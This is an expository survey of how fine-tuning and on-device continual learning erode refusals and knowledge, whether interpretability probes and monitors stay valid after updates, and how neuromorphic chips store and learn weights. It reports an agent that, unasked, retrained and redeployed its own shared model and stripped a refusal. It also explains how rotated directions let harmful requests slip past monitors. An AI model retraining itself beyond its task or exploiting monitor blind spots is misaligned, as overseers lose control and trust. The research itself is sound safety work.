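The loss of refusals has been studied the longest. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning, meaning further training on a specific task, could weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contained nothing harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same effect in two 7-billion-weight models, Llama-2 and Mistral, after training on school maths problems, sentiment labels and code. An ordinary accuracy test on maths would not reveal the change. Such studies usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a response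 rated unsafe by a judge, generally another language model.

The damage may be shallower than it looks. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. This would explain why alignment breaks easily but can be recovered.

Not every experiment finds a clear loss. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 9-billion-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 pieces of correct medical advice. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 87% to 79%, but this drop was within the variation Kaplan measured when nothing had changed. On questions about whether the model would seek more resources or access than its task needed, the share of good answers went from 95.6% to 96.6%. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, also showed little or no detectable drift on those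 questions after the same training.

These null results don't rule out smaller changes, because with only 35 harmful requests, the test could reliably detect only changes of at least about 11 to 23 points. Many reports of drift or of no drift omit this kind of calculation, so it is hard to know what they could have missed.

Kaplan then replaced some of the correct advice with subtly harmful advice. When 75% of the advice was harmful, the model seemed unaffected as long as it reasoned step by step before answering. It scored 1.2 points lower on the resource-seeking questions than the version trained on correct advice, too little to count as a change. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a device could pass its safety test with full reasoning and then run with less or none. Because the data was deliberately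 harmful, the experiment gives little evidence of how often ordinary use causes such drift, but it shows that a careful behavioural test can miss a large change in the weights.

### What new facts do to everything else

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, measured the side effects of teaching new facts to three language models of about 3 to 4 billion weights. They trained each model for 300 updates on 9,600 short questions and answers, drawn either from recent biomedical articles or from technical documents on energy and engineering.

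The models learned a fair number of the facts but got much worse at almost everything that required a written answer. Scores on four tests of instruction-following, maths, reasoning and coding fell by an average of 35 points. In the most striking case, one model's accuracy at following explicit instructions dropped from 71% to 9%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by only 0.4 points on average. Shi and colleagues scored MMLU by checking which listed option the model rated most likely, so the model didn't have to write an answer.

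Much of the damage coincided with shorter answers, which the models had learned from the brief training examples. Typical responses on the instruction-following test shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter, in lowercase, urging a friend to vote, one model returned a single sentence that began with a capital. An auditor who reran only the multiple-choice test would have seen almost no change.

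A model that learns a new fact may also apply it in contexts where it doesn't belong, which *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) calls priming. The researchers tested 1,320 varied texts and found that priming depended on how improbable the model had rated a text's key word before learning the text. To the four texts that caused the most priming, they added wording that led up to the surprising word more gradually. This cut priming by a median of 75% in one family of models and 50% in two others, without removing the fact itself.

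New facts are also more likely to disrupt old knowledge that resembles them. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), researchers taught a model that an invented city, Bergadena, was in Greece, and the model began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they replaced the city-like name with a meaningless code, the errors didn't appear, even with many new facts. Testers can therefore start with the old knowledge that most resembles the new material, since it is most at risk.

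Effects on values seem less consistent. The 2026 forum post *learning new facts can change llm behaviour* describes a model trained to believe that a research consortium had found advanced language models to qualify as moral persons. The model's answers about the moral importance of AI changed significantly in some contexts but barely in others.

Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes an experiment based on the *Terminator* films. Researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the second film's hero. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film came out, the model adopted the villain's goals instead, which a test that never mentioned the year would have missed.

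### Mixing in earlier material

Rehearsal, or replay, is the defence against forgetting mentioned earlier, in which developers mix old data into new training. Shi and colleagues wanted to know which material works best. Before training, they had the original model answer 9,600 general instructions and saved the answers. During training, the updated model had to learn the new facts while staying close to the original on those answers. It minimised

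L = L_new + 0.25 × D(p₀ ‖ p)

where L_new is the error on the new facts and D measures how far the model's probabilities for each next word fragment, p, have moved from the original model's, p₀. They then changed what the model had to stay close to. The figures below are averages over three models and two subjects, in percentage points:

| Where the model had to match the original | Gain on new facts | Average loss on five general tests |
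|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| On the new subject's answers | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| On text the original wrote without a prompt | 15.6 | 9.2 |
| On the original's answers to general instructions | 15.5 | 2.4 |

Rehearsal removed most of the damage without reducing how much the model learned, but only when the rehearsed material resembled the way people use the model. Low-rank adaptation, the small add-on described earlier, cut the loss to 13.7 points, but this was partly because the model learned less, gaining only 5.1 points on the new facts.

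A simpler version trained on the model's own saved answers as plain text and lost 3.1 points. It is more practical for a device because it doesn't need a second copy of the model running during training. Replacing the model's answers with ready-made ones from a dataset increased the drop to 7.5 points.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports a less encouraging result. Teaching a model facts about new individuals quickly reduced its recall of those it already knew, and replaying existing knowledge only partly prevented this. This is compatible with the result from Shi and colleagues, who measured general skills such as following instructions, which a sample of typical requests can exercise. Thousands of separate facts are harder to protect because those that are not replayed are protected only indirectly.

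Shi and colleagues also did not test refusals, so their 2.4 points are not evidence about safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) observes that work on rehearsal and similar methods has concentrated on keeping learned tasks and has paid less attention to alignment. Researchers have begun to address this. *Unforgotten Safety* treats a lost refusal as another forgotten skill and adapts these methods to protect it. Before a device is released, someone would still have to decide which safety behaviour it should rehearse and reserve storage for the examples.

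### One round of training or thousands

The language-model experiments above mostly involve a single round of training. A device that learns in use would go through many, each starting from the result of the last. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that if one round weakens refusals, a sequence of rounds in different subjects should compound the damage, and says that earlier defences handle only a single round. The concern is reasonable, but the damage might instead level off, or a later round might undo some of it.

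*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers on agents that modify themselves, cites evidence that experience from harmless tasks can make web-browsing agents and agents that control simulated bodies less safe. It also finds little work that repairs a fault, lets the agent resume learning and then checks whether the fault returns. A device that keeps learning is in this situation when its maker fixes it and it goes back to its owner.

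*Beyond Perplexity* (2026) notes that researchers studying language models that update during use usually report better prediction of text, higher accuracy on long documents or higher reward. Those results show that the model adapted to what it was reading, but not whether it will remember a user's correction next week or what else will have changed by then.

The image experiments suggest that the length of a run matters a great deal. ETA performed very well on a stream of 750,000 images but failed on one ten times longer. Shi and colleagues' models went through 300 updates, compared with about 117,000 in each of Press and colleagues' runs. The comparison is loose because the models and training signals differ, but 300 updates are too few to show what a language model will do after a year of learning from its users.

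### An agent that replaced its own model

In all these experiments, people decided that the model should learn. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), the security company Irregular described a case where they didn't. The same model powered an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language and a coding agent that maintained the application. Researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong results and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training.

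In a laboratory test, an agent traced a fault to the model it shared with an application, fine-tuned that model and put the new version into service. This changed both the application and every future copy of the agent. The test gave the agent access to the weights, training tools and the means to install a new model, which few small devices would provide. Agents were less likely to propose retraining when there was an obvious fix in the application, and even capable agents didn't reliably complete the whole process.

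Irregular also showed that a model updated in this way could absorb sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the source, which is a small example of a new capability. It showed too that such an update could remove a refusal the model had learned, which is a loss of safety behaviour. The application had initially scored 0% on the query language, so the obvious test of the repair was to check whether that score rose, but this test would have detected neither change.

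## Experiments on whether explanations of a model survive its updates

Behavioural tests detect only the changes that somebody thought to test for. In the CodeBot article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez therefore proposes checking the model's internals too. If researchers had identified the 50 internal features that produce refusals, for example, software could check those 50 after every batch of updates. That would be quicker than trying thousands of prompts, and it might reveal damage while the model still passed its behavioural tests. Barez acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet. The proposal also depends on what researchers learned about a model's internals staying true when its weights change, which experiments have begun to test.

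### What an explanation refers to

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. An interpretability finding is a claim about what some part of this process does. The part may be a neuron (one number in the list), a direction (a weighted combination of the numbers), a feature (a direction that corresponds to something recognisable, such as legal language) or a circuit (several connected parts that carry out a task together).

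The refusal direction is a well-studied example. Researchers compute it by averaging a layer's activations for harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing this direction from a chat model's activations nearly eliminated its refusals of harmful requests, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

A direction that marks harmful requests in one set of weights can move when the model is updated. Suppose a layer has only two activations, a₁ and a₂. Harmless requests cluster around (0, 0) and harmful ones around (2, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. A monitor raises an alarm when a₁ exceeds 1. An update then rotates the harmful cluster by an angle θ, so its centre moves to (2 cos θ, 2 sin θ). The later layers learn to use the new direction at the same time, so the model separates harmful requests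 from harmless ones as well as before, but the monitor still reads only a₁.

| Rotation | Average reading for harmful requests | Harmful requests missed | Chance that a harmful request reads higher than a harmless one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 2% | 99.8% |
| 30° | 1.73 | 7% | 99% |
| 60° | 1.00 | 50% | 92% |
| 90° | 0.00 | 98% | 50% |

At 60°, the monitor misses half of the harmful requests, although it still ranks them above harmless ones 92% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would reduce misses to 16% but raise false alarms from 2% to 16%. At 90°, no threshold helps, so someone has to find the new direction.

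An update can also damage the information itself. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, measure how cleanly a layer represents feature i by its allocated capacity:

C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²

Here φ_i is the feature's vector, and the sum runs over all features in the layer. Two features of equal length at right angles each have a capacity of 1. If an update rotates one until it is 30° from the other, both capacities fall to 0.57, and later layers can't fully separate the features again. A feature that moves without losing capacity is recoverable, because the part that reads it can be realigned.

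In the simplified network that Masip and colleagues analyse, ordinary training doesn't change a feature that the new task never activates. But weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights slightly at each training step, makes unused features fade. If the same holds in real networks, a refusal mechanism could weaken simply because a device's owner never makes a harmful request.

### Old probes on new models

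A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of activations, like the monitor in the example. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful requests in four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to a chat model and a reasoning model that developers had made from the same base. The reasoning models had been heavily retrained on 800,000 samples prepared with a stronger model.

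The direction separating harmful from harmless requests rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the probes worked about as well as before. On the base models, they had an 88% to 93% chance of ranking a harmful request above a harmless one. On the reasoning models, that chance changed by −1.1 to +2.7 percentage points, and the change on a separate set of prompts was −1.5 to +5.3 points. If the rotation had the same effect as in the two-dimensional example, the probes would have kept 82% to 86% of the separation available in the reasoning models. They kept 88% to 98%, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' output.

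The probes' false alarm rates were less stable than their rankings. At the same threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. An operator could reuse the probe but would have to set a new threshold.

The original explanation may also have been weaker than it seemed. On the separate prompts, one probe scored just 3 points higher than a classifier given only the text, which suggests that the probe relied heavily on alarming words. Such a probe could keep working after an update even if the model's representation of harm had changed.

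These results are encouraging for an occasional large update, but they don't establish how accurate a probe would be after thousands of small ones. The size of the rotation wouldn't be enough to predict this either, since Tsatsos found no clear relation between the angle and the change in accuracy.

### The same dictionary, different features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Researchers can label these entries. Tsatsos cites a 2024 test in which a dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version itself. The transfer failed for Gemma v1 2B.

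In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on six pairs of base and chat models. The old dictionaries described the chat models' activations only 7% to 8% worse, and most of that loss came from using chat text as input rather than from the change in weights. However, the two versions often activated different features in the dictionary. In Gemma-2-2B, the team listed the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests in each version, and only five appeared on both lists.

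When Galichin and colleagues removed a direction rebuilt from the chat model's 64 features, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. Removing a direction rebuilt from the base model's features left the share at about 70%. Someone who had chosen 50 features to monitor before this training would mostly have been checking the wrong ones. But the base model had not yet learned to refuse as a chat model does, so the experiment is better evidence about how a refusal mechanism forms than about whether an existing one lasts.

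Smaller updates can also change the list of active features. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained a small chat model, Gemma 3 1B, on up to 2,000 examples of one task at a time. The cosine similarity between old and new activations, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, never fell below 0.96. The similarity between the dictionary's descriptions of those activations fell as low as 0.557 in a late layer. A dictionary entry becomes active only above a threshold, so a slight shift in activations can switch many entries on or off. The same update can therefore look small by one reasonable measure of drift and large by another, and Chopra's figures don't show how much of the change affects what the model does.

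### Comparing two versions directly

An auditor who has kept the original weights can run the same inputs through the original and updated models and compare their activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that even simple differences between these activations reveal training on a narrow subject.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for both models, so researchers can separate shared features from those that only one model has. Training it requires both sets of weights, a common set of inputs and enough computing power. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used 131,072 features to compare a Llama model with a Qwen model. Its dictionary could translate a steering vector from one model to the other. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

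Updates on a device would usually be far smaller than the difference between Llama and Qwen, and small changes are harder to find. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) says that existing crosscoder training is not sensitive enough to recover the subtle shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning, and it proposes a version designed for them. The work closest to continual learning on a device is by Masip and colleagues, who used crosscoders to trace features through an image network as it learned a sequence of tasks. They did this in a laboratory, and a wristband would have to send its weights to someone with a larger computer for the same analysis.

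### When the mechanism and the behaviour disagree

Monitoring a mechanism is useful only if its condition helps predict behaviour, and the evidence for refusals is mixed. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, found that the refusal direction moved steadily during ordinary fine-tuning in three language models, most sharply in the first of ten passes through the data. Penalising changes along the original direction reduced the loss of refusals, which supports the view that this drift is one cause of the loss. Strong penalties also made the models worse at the new tasks.

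Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, found a much looser connection. They trained Mistral-7B on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, with different methods of protecting its safety behaviour. These are averages over three orderings of the tasks:

| Version of Mistral-7B | Similarity to original refusal direction | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests that sound dangerous |
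|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Trained on the tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Also trained on examples of safe answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Also trained to match the original's outputs | 0.976 | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Both kinds of protection | 0.960 | 7.1% | 60.5% |

The direction had rotated by almost the same angle in the second and third versions, so a monitor that measured only that angle could not have told them apart, even though one complied with most harmful requests and the other with hardly any.

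The last version is the clearest evidence that a model's behaviour can change even when the direction is preserved. The direction and its strength stayed close to the original, but the model became far less willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests. An audit report on the original would have been badly wrong about this version. The fourth version stayed close to the original in both direction and behaviour, but the original already complied with half of the harmful requests, so preserving its mechanism also preserved that fault.

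After an update, refusals can also depend on something other than the refusal direction. In the original Llama-3-8B, removing this direction eliminated 69% of refusals. After the model was trained on examples of safe answers, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the direction again, and removing the new one eliminated only 6% of refusals. An auditor who checked that direction would learn little about whether the updated model will refuse.

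A check may fail even when nothing has changed. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) re-estimated refusal directions from resampled sets of prompts and usually got similarities above 0.9. In some layers of retrained Qwen3-8B models they were only 0.7 to 0.8, so a similarity of 0.75 there could come from the choice of prompts. A check can also miss a real change. *RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes a change in the refusal region itself from a change in how strongly harmful requests activate it, and a monitor that compares only directions would miss a change in activation strength.

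### Whether internal changes give early warning

A network's internal activity normally changes as it keeps learning. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained a network on 18 simple cognitive tasks in sequence, mixing in examples from earlier ones. Accuracy on nearly every old task stayed at 95% or higher, but the correlation between old and new activity patterns for the same inputs fell to 0.59. The review *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) describes similar behavior in brains, where individual neurons change their responses while the information in large groups of neurons stays comparatively stable.

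An alarm triggered by any internal change in the model would therefore go off constantly. Preventing these changes is also a poor solution. When Si and Qin forced an image network to keep its old representations, the network kept its accuracy on the first task but learned later tasks less well.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that largely succeeds in picking out harmful changes. It is meant to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful data leads a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Before training, they extracted seven directions from each of four models, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every 10 training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction.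 A statistical model, fitted to earlier runs with known results, used these seven measurements to predict the rate of misaligned answers. The monitor raised an alarm if the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

On held-out training data, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 safe ones. With seven random directions instead, it missed 44% of the dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of directions mattered. The monitor also handled harmless drift. In a matched experiment on advice about extreme sports, safe advice moved one model's activations 72% as far as dangerous advice did, but the predicted rate of misaligned answers was only 21% as high.

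The monitor gave little advance warning, however. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, four triggered the alarm before the model's answers crossed the 6% line, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. This is evidence against Barez's hope of catching damage early, but only for fairly short training runs on harmful data. Slow drift over months of use might leave more time between the internal change and the behavioural one. Nghiem and colleagues see the monitor mainly as a screening tool that takes little compute and helps decide when to run a full behavioural test.

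The monitor also depends on conditions that a learning device may not meet. Calibrating it requires examples of training that went wrong. When Nghiem and colleagues applied monitors calibrated on LoRA training to runs that updated all the weights, the monitors missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. A monitor transferred to a larger Qwen model missed every dangerous checkpoint before recalibration and 16% afterward. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training started, and recalibration didn't restore comparable reliability. On a device that keeps learning, one missed change could therefore make the next harder to detect.

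### Little evidence for spiking networks

Almost all of these experiments concern language models and conventional image networks. Methods exist for explaining spiking networks, the kind that neuromorphic chips run, but they explain one trained network at a time. *Visual explanations from spiking neural networks using inter-spike intervals* (Kim and Panda, 2021) turned the gaps between spikes into heatmaps showing which parts of an image contributed to a prediction. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) used logic solvers to explain how a network classified handwritten digits, with a guarantee that no explanation includes completely irrelevant pixels. The guarantee applies only to the network analysed, so new weights would require a new analysis.

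*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) comes closest to testing whether an explanation lasts. The researchers identified groups of neurons that tend to fire together with a particular neuron in the next layer, then kept each group's membership fixed while they changed the input images. Random noise and deliberate distortions disrupted each group's usual effect on its next-layer neuron, especially in the early and middle layers. A monitor based on these groups could therefore raise an alarm because of a dirty lens, even if the weights had not changed.

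The researchers did not train the network further and recheck the same groups. Nobody appears to have published such a test for any explanation of a spiking network, in simulation or on a chip. An auditor of a neuromorphic device that learns would have to repeat the analysis after each change or rely on tests of the device's behaviour.

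## Laboratory tests of chips that learn

Some neuromorphic chips change the weights of their artificial synapses as they run. Researchers have measured how accurately these chips learn and how much energy they use. One team also put a learning chip in a neutron beam, which incidentally showed how hard it is to tell afterwards what changed a weight.

### What two spikes do to a weight

Many of these chips use some form of spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP. A synapse grows stronger if the neuron that sends a signal fires just before the neuron that receives it, and weaker if the sender fires just after. Let Δt be the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's. In the usual form, which *Devices, Functions, and Applications of Artificial Neuromorphic Visual Systems* and *Bio-Inspired Autonomous Learning Algorithm With Application to Mobile Robot Obstacle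 Avoidance* both describe, the change in weight is

Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

A₊ and A₋ set the size of the change, while τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly it shrinks as the gap between the spikes grows.

Suppose a synapse has a weight of 0.500, with both A values at 0.10 and both τ values at 20 milliseconds. If the sending neuron fires 10 milliseconds before the receiving one, the weight rises by 0.10 × e^(−0.5), or 0.061, to 0.561. If it fires 10 milliseconds later than the receiving one, the weight falls to 0.439. A gap of 40 milliseconds changes the weight by only 0.014.

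Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) does not use correct answers, so what the chip learns depends on the timing of the signals its sensors pick up. *STDP and STDP variations with memristors for spiking neuromorphic learning systems* points out that the updates happen while the neurons are passing signals and computing. Ordinary training alternates between computing an answer and updating the weights, which gives developers a pause in which to save a copy. A chip running STDP has no such pause unless its designers build one in.

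Some chips add a third factor, such as a reward, so that they learn useful patterns rather than any pattern that repeats. Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2018), in *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation*, taught a chip to play a simplified version of the video game Pong with the rule

Δw = β(R − b)e

Here e is a running record of spike timing at the synapse, R is the reward, b is the reward the chip usually gets on that task, and β is the learning rate. With β = 0.1, e = 0.6 and b = 0.4, a reward of 1 raises the weight by 0.036 and a reward of 0 lowers it by 0.024, even though the spikes are the same. To reconstruct the change, an investigator would need a record of the rewards as well as the spikes.

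### The simpler rule in ODIN

STDP requires each synapse to keep track of spike times, which takes up space on the chip. ODIN, a digital processor with an open design, avoids this. Frenkel, Lefebvre and colleagues (2018), in *A 0.086-mm² 12.7-pJ/SOP 64k-Synapse 256-Neuron Online-Learning Digital Spiking Neuromorphic Processor*, describe its rule, spike-driven synaptic plasticity or SDSP. When an input spike arrives, the chip looks only at the receiving neuron. It checks V, the neuron's electrical charge towards its next spike, and Ca, a "calcium" count of how active the neuron has been recently:

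w → w + 1 if V ≥ θₘ and θ₁ ≤ Ca < θ₃

w → w − 1 if V < θₘ and θ₁ ≤ Ca < θ₂

The user sets the θ values, which are thresholds. The synapse's weight rises by one unit if the neuron is close to firing and falls by one if it isn't. The weight doesn't change when the neuron has been too quiet or too active, which helps prevent overfitting.

The ODIN chip has 256 neurons and 65,536 synapses. Each weight is a whole number from 0 to 7, stored in three bits, and a fourth bit switches learning on or off for that synapse. An optional mechanism moves each weight towards 0 or 7 whenever an external timing signal arrives. Repeated signals raise a weight of 5 to 7 and lower a weight of 2 to 0, even if the chip receives no new data.

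A ten-neuron network on the ODIN chip recognised 84.5% of handwritten test digits after one pass through 6,000 small training images. It used 15 billionths of a joule per test digit. This accuracy is poor for such an easy task, but the chip is tiny and learned from very little data.

### Getting the weights out

Some neuromorphic chips cannot learn. *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019) lists no on-chip learning for IBM's TrueNorth, while Intel's first Loihi chip supported several forms of spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a learning rule based on the timing of spikes. Even when hardware allows learning, developers often don't use it. Renner, Sheldon and colleagues wrote in *The backpropagation algorithm implemented on spiking neuromorphic hardware* (2024) that neuromorphic systems had relied almost entirely on weights trained elsewhere. They ran backpropagation,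 the standard training method for neural networks, entirely on a Loihi chip and reached 95.7% accuracy on handwritten digits.

Chips that do learn differ in how they store a weight, and this determines what an auditor can recover:

| Hardware | How it stores a weight | How it learns | What a read-out gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Three-bit number | SDSP, switchable at each synapse | The exact weight |
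| Loihi 2 | Number of up to eight bits | Programmable rules, including a third factor | The exact weight, though frequent reading slows the chip |
| BrainScaleS-2 prototype | Six-bit number that drives analogue circuits | Programs on a built-in processor | The exact number, but not its exact effect |
| Memristor array | Difference between two electrical conductances | Voltage pulses | A measurement |

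ODIN is the easiest to inspect because a standard serial port gives access to every synapse. Anyone with access to this port can also write to the synapses and change what the chip has learned.

Loihi 2, Intel's current research chip, has up to 128 cores that hold the neurons and synapses. Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2* describes six small built-in processors that handle configuration and monitoring, and an instruction that sends data from a neuron to them. But these processors can't easily track every update. In *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025) explain that reading, rescaling and rewriting a whole set of weights at each update would interrupt the cores and cause delays. They designed a learning rule that avoids this step. Taking occasional snapshots should be much less disruptive, but would miss any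 change that was reversed between snapshots.

BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, combines digital weights with analogue neurons. On the prototype that learned Pong, a processor could read the weights one row at a time. The weights are exact, but the circuits that use them vary because of small manufacturing differences. Wunderlich and colleagues calibrated each neuron's timing to within 5% of its target, and *Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2020) reports that calibration equalised synaptic strength to a precision of 7%. Learning then compensated for the remaining differences, for example, by giving a sluggish neuron larger weights. An auditor therefore can't tell from a large weight's value alone whether it reflects something in the data or a weak circuit.

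A memristor is a component whose conductance (its ability to carry current) changes when it receives a suitable voltage pulse. In *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) represent each weight as the difference between the conductances of two memristors, G⁺ − G⁻. Their method uses only pulses that lower conductance, so it reduces G⁺ to lower the weight and G⁻ to raise it. Because the effect of each pulse is partly random, an investigator with the starting weights and a complete list of pulses could only estimate the array's final weights. On a digital chip whose learning rule has no random part, the investigator could recompute the final weights exactly from the starting weights and all the recorded inputs.

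Memristors can also change when not in use. *Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors* (2025) defines conductance drift as the loss of a programmed value over time, even with no voltage applied. Refreshing the components can restore the weights, but this uses energy. Renaudineau and colleagues set 3,456 memristors to conductances between 16 and 100 microsiemens and left them for 90 days. The conductance of 90.7% of them changed by less than 3 microsiemens, while roughly 320 changed by at least that much.

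The trained classifiers kept their accuracy for at least a month. But an auditor can't require an exact match with the released weights, because drift would make even a device that no one has tampered with fail. Any tolerance wide enough to allow for drift would also permit small changes with other causes.

### Accuracy and energy on real chips

Hajizada and colleagues ran one of the most complete tests of continual learning on a neuromorphic chip. A frozen network turned video frames of household and office objects into lists of features, and Loihi 2 learned to recognise 40 classes from those features. It saw each frame once and learned from it before the next arrived. The comparison methods ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer made for robots and similar devices. After 25 rounds of videos, the results were as follows:

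| Method and processor | Accuracy | Time per learning step | Energy per learning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, Loihi 2 | 90.0% | 0.33 ms | 0.05 mJ |
| Prototypes, Jetson CPU | 93.0% | 0.54 ms | 3.52 mJ |
| Replay of stored examples, Jetson GPU | 90.8% | 2.41 ms | 17.04 mJ |
| Statistical classifier (SLDA), Jetson GPU | 96.2% | 2.15 ms | 20.17 mJ |

Loihi 2 used 341 times less energy than replay and was almost as accurate. The saving for a whole device would be smaller, because these figures leave out the energy used by the frozen network that extracts the features. The most accurate method was a conventional one, so a maker whose device has energy to spare might reasonably choose it.

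The Loihi 2 system learns by storing prototypes, which are typical examples of each class, and gives each new input the class of the prototype it most resembles. In this version, the chip never alters a stored prototype, and adds another when it misclassifies an input. Hajizada and colleagues count this as a limitation because the chip needs about twice as many prototypes as a version that adjusts them. The version that adjusts prototypes has so far run only in simulation.

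An auditor can easily check the earlier prototypes, because they should still match their recorded values exactly. Any difference points to a fault or interference. Even if they all match, the chip may behave differently, since it can assign inputs to a new prototype that it used to assign to an older one.

*CLANE* (2026) used Loihi 2 to learn to recognize human actions from event cameras, which record changes in brightness. The chip used 95 times less energy and learned 10 times faster than conventional hardware running the same learning algorithm, but its accuracy was 2.6% lower. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to the chip's lower numerical precision and a simplified way of creating prototypes. A learning procedure tested in ordinary software may therefore differ slightly from the one the chip runs.

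Memristor arrays are at an earlier stage. Renaudineau and colleagues trained a single layer to distinguish four species of bear, using features from a frozen image network. The array did the multiplications and stored the updates, while outside software calculated them. Accuracy averaged 69.5% over five runs, ranging from 65.3% to 76.7%. Two-layer networks on up to 8,064 memristors reached 89.5% to 90.0%. For these, the team measured and changed the real conductances but did the multiplications in software to save time.

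The learning pulses used 460 times less energy than the usual method, which repeatedly adjusts and checks each memristor. Reading can also disturb stored values, so the team read trained models intensively for 25 hours. Accuracy remained stable with the new pulses, while a comparable model programmed conventionally lost nearly three percentage points.

These physical tests are more informative about variation than simulations that assume it. *M2RU* (2025), for example, simulated a memristor design for continual learning and assumed 10% variability. In the real arrays, some memristors hardly responded to pulses in the expected way, and a few tended to move in the wrong direction.

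### A learning chip in a neutron beam

High-energy particles can flip bits in a chip's memory, which is a particular concern in aircraft and spacecraft. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) tested how such errors affect ODIN. They implemented ODIN's design on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, and placed the FPGA in a neutron beam at the ChipIR facility in Britain.

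They chose an FPGA that keeps its configuration in flash memory, because radiation doesn't easily alter it. They also built three copies of the control and communication circuits, so that a fault in one copy wouldn't cut off contact with the chip. During exposure, a computer sent ODIN images of handwritten digits, recorded its answers and periodically copied out its synaptic memory. Fluence is the number of particles that pass through each square centimetre:

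| Test | Runs | Time in beam | Fluence (particles per cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 images, learning on | 21 | 7 h 10 min | 1.14 × 10¹¹ |
| 6,000 images, learning off | 21 | 7 h 10 min | 1.18 × 10¹¹ |
| 60,000 images, learning on | 6 | 27 h 37 min | 4.03 × 10¹¹ |

To count the flips, Nijsink and colleagues compared the synaptic memory before and after exposure. They used only the tests with learning off, because otherwise they might have counted learned changes as radiation damage. They found 492 flipped bits. Dividing by the fluence gives the memory's cross-section, a measure of how easily neutrons disturb it:

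σ = 492 / (1.18 × 10¹¹) = 4.17 × 10⁻⁹ cm²

In this beam, that meant a flip about every 46 seconds. The beam is far more intense than natural radiation, so this figure is a measure of the memory's response and can't be used as a product's failure rate.

ODIN initially recognised about 82% of the digits, and its accuracy stayed stable in the short runs, with or without learning. This is only modest evidence of robustness. The network used ten of ODIN's 256 neurons, and only 10,240 of the 262,144 bits in synaptic memory affected its answers, so a neutron hit one of those bits only about every 20 minutes, or roughly once per short run.

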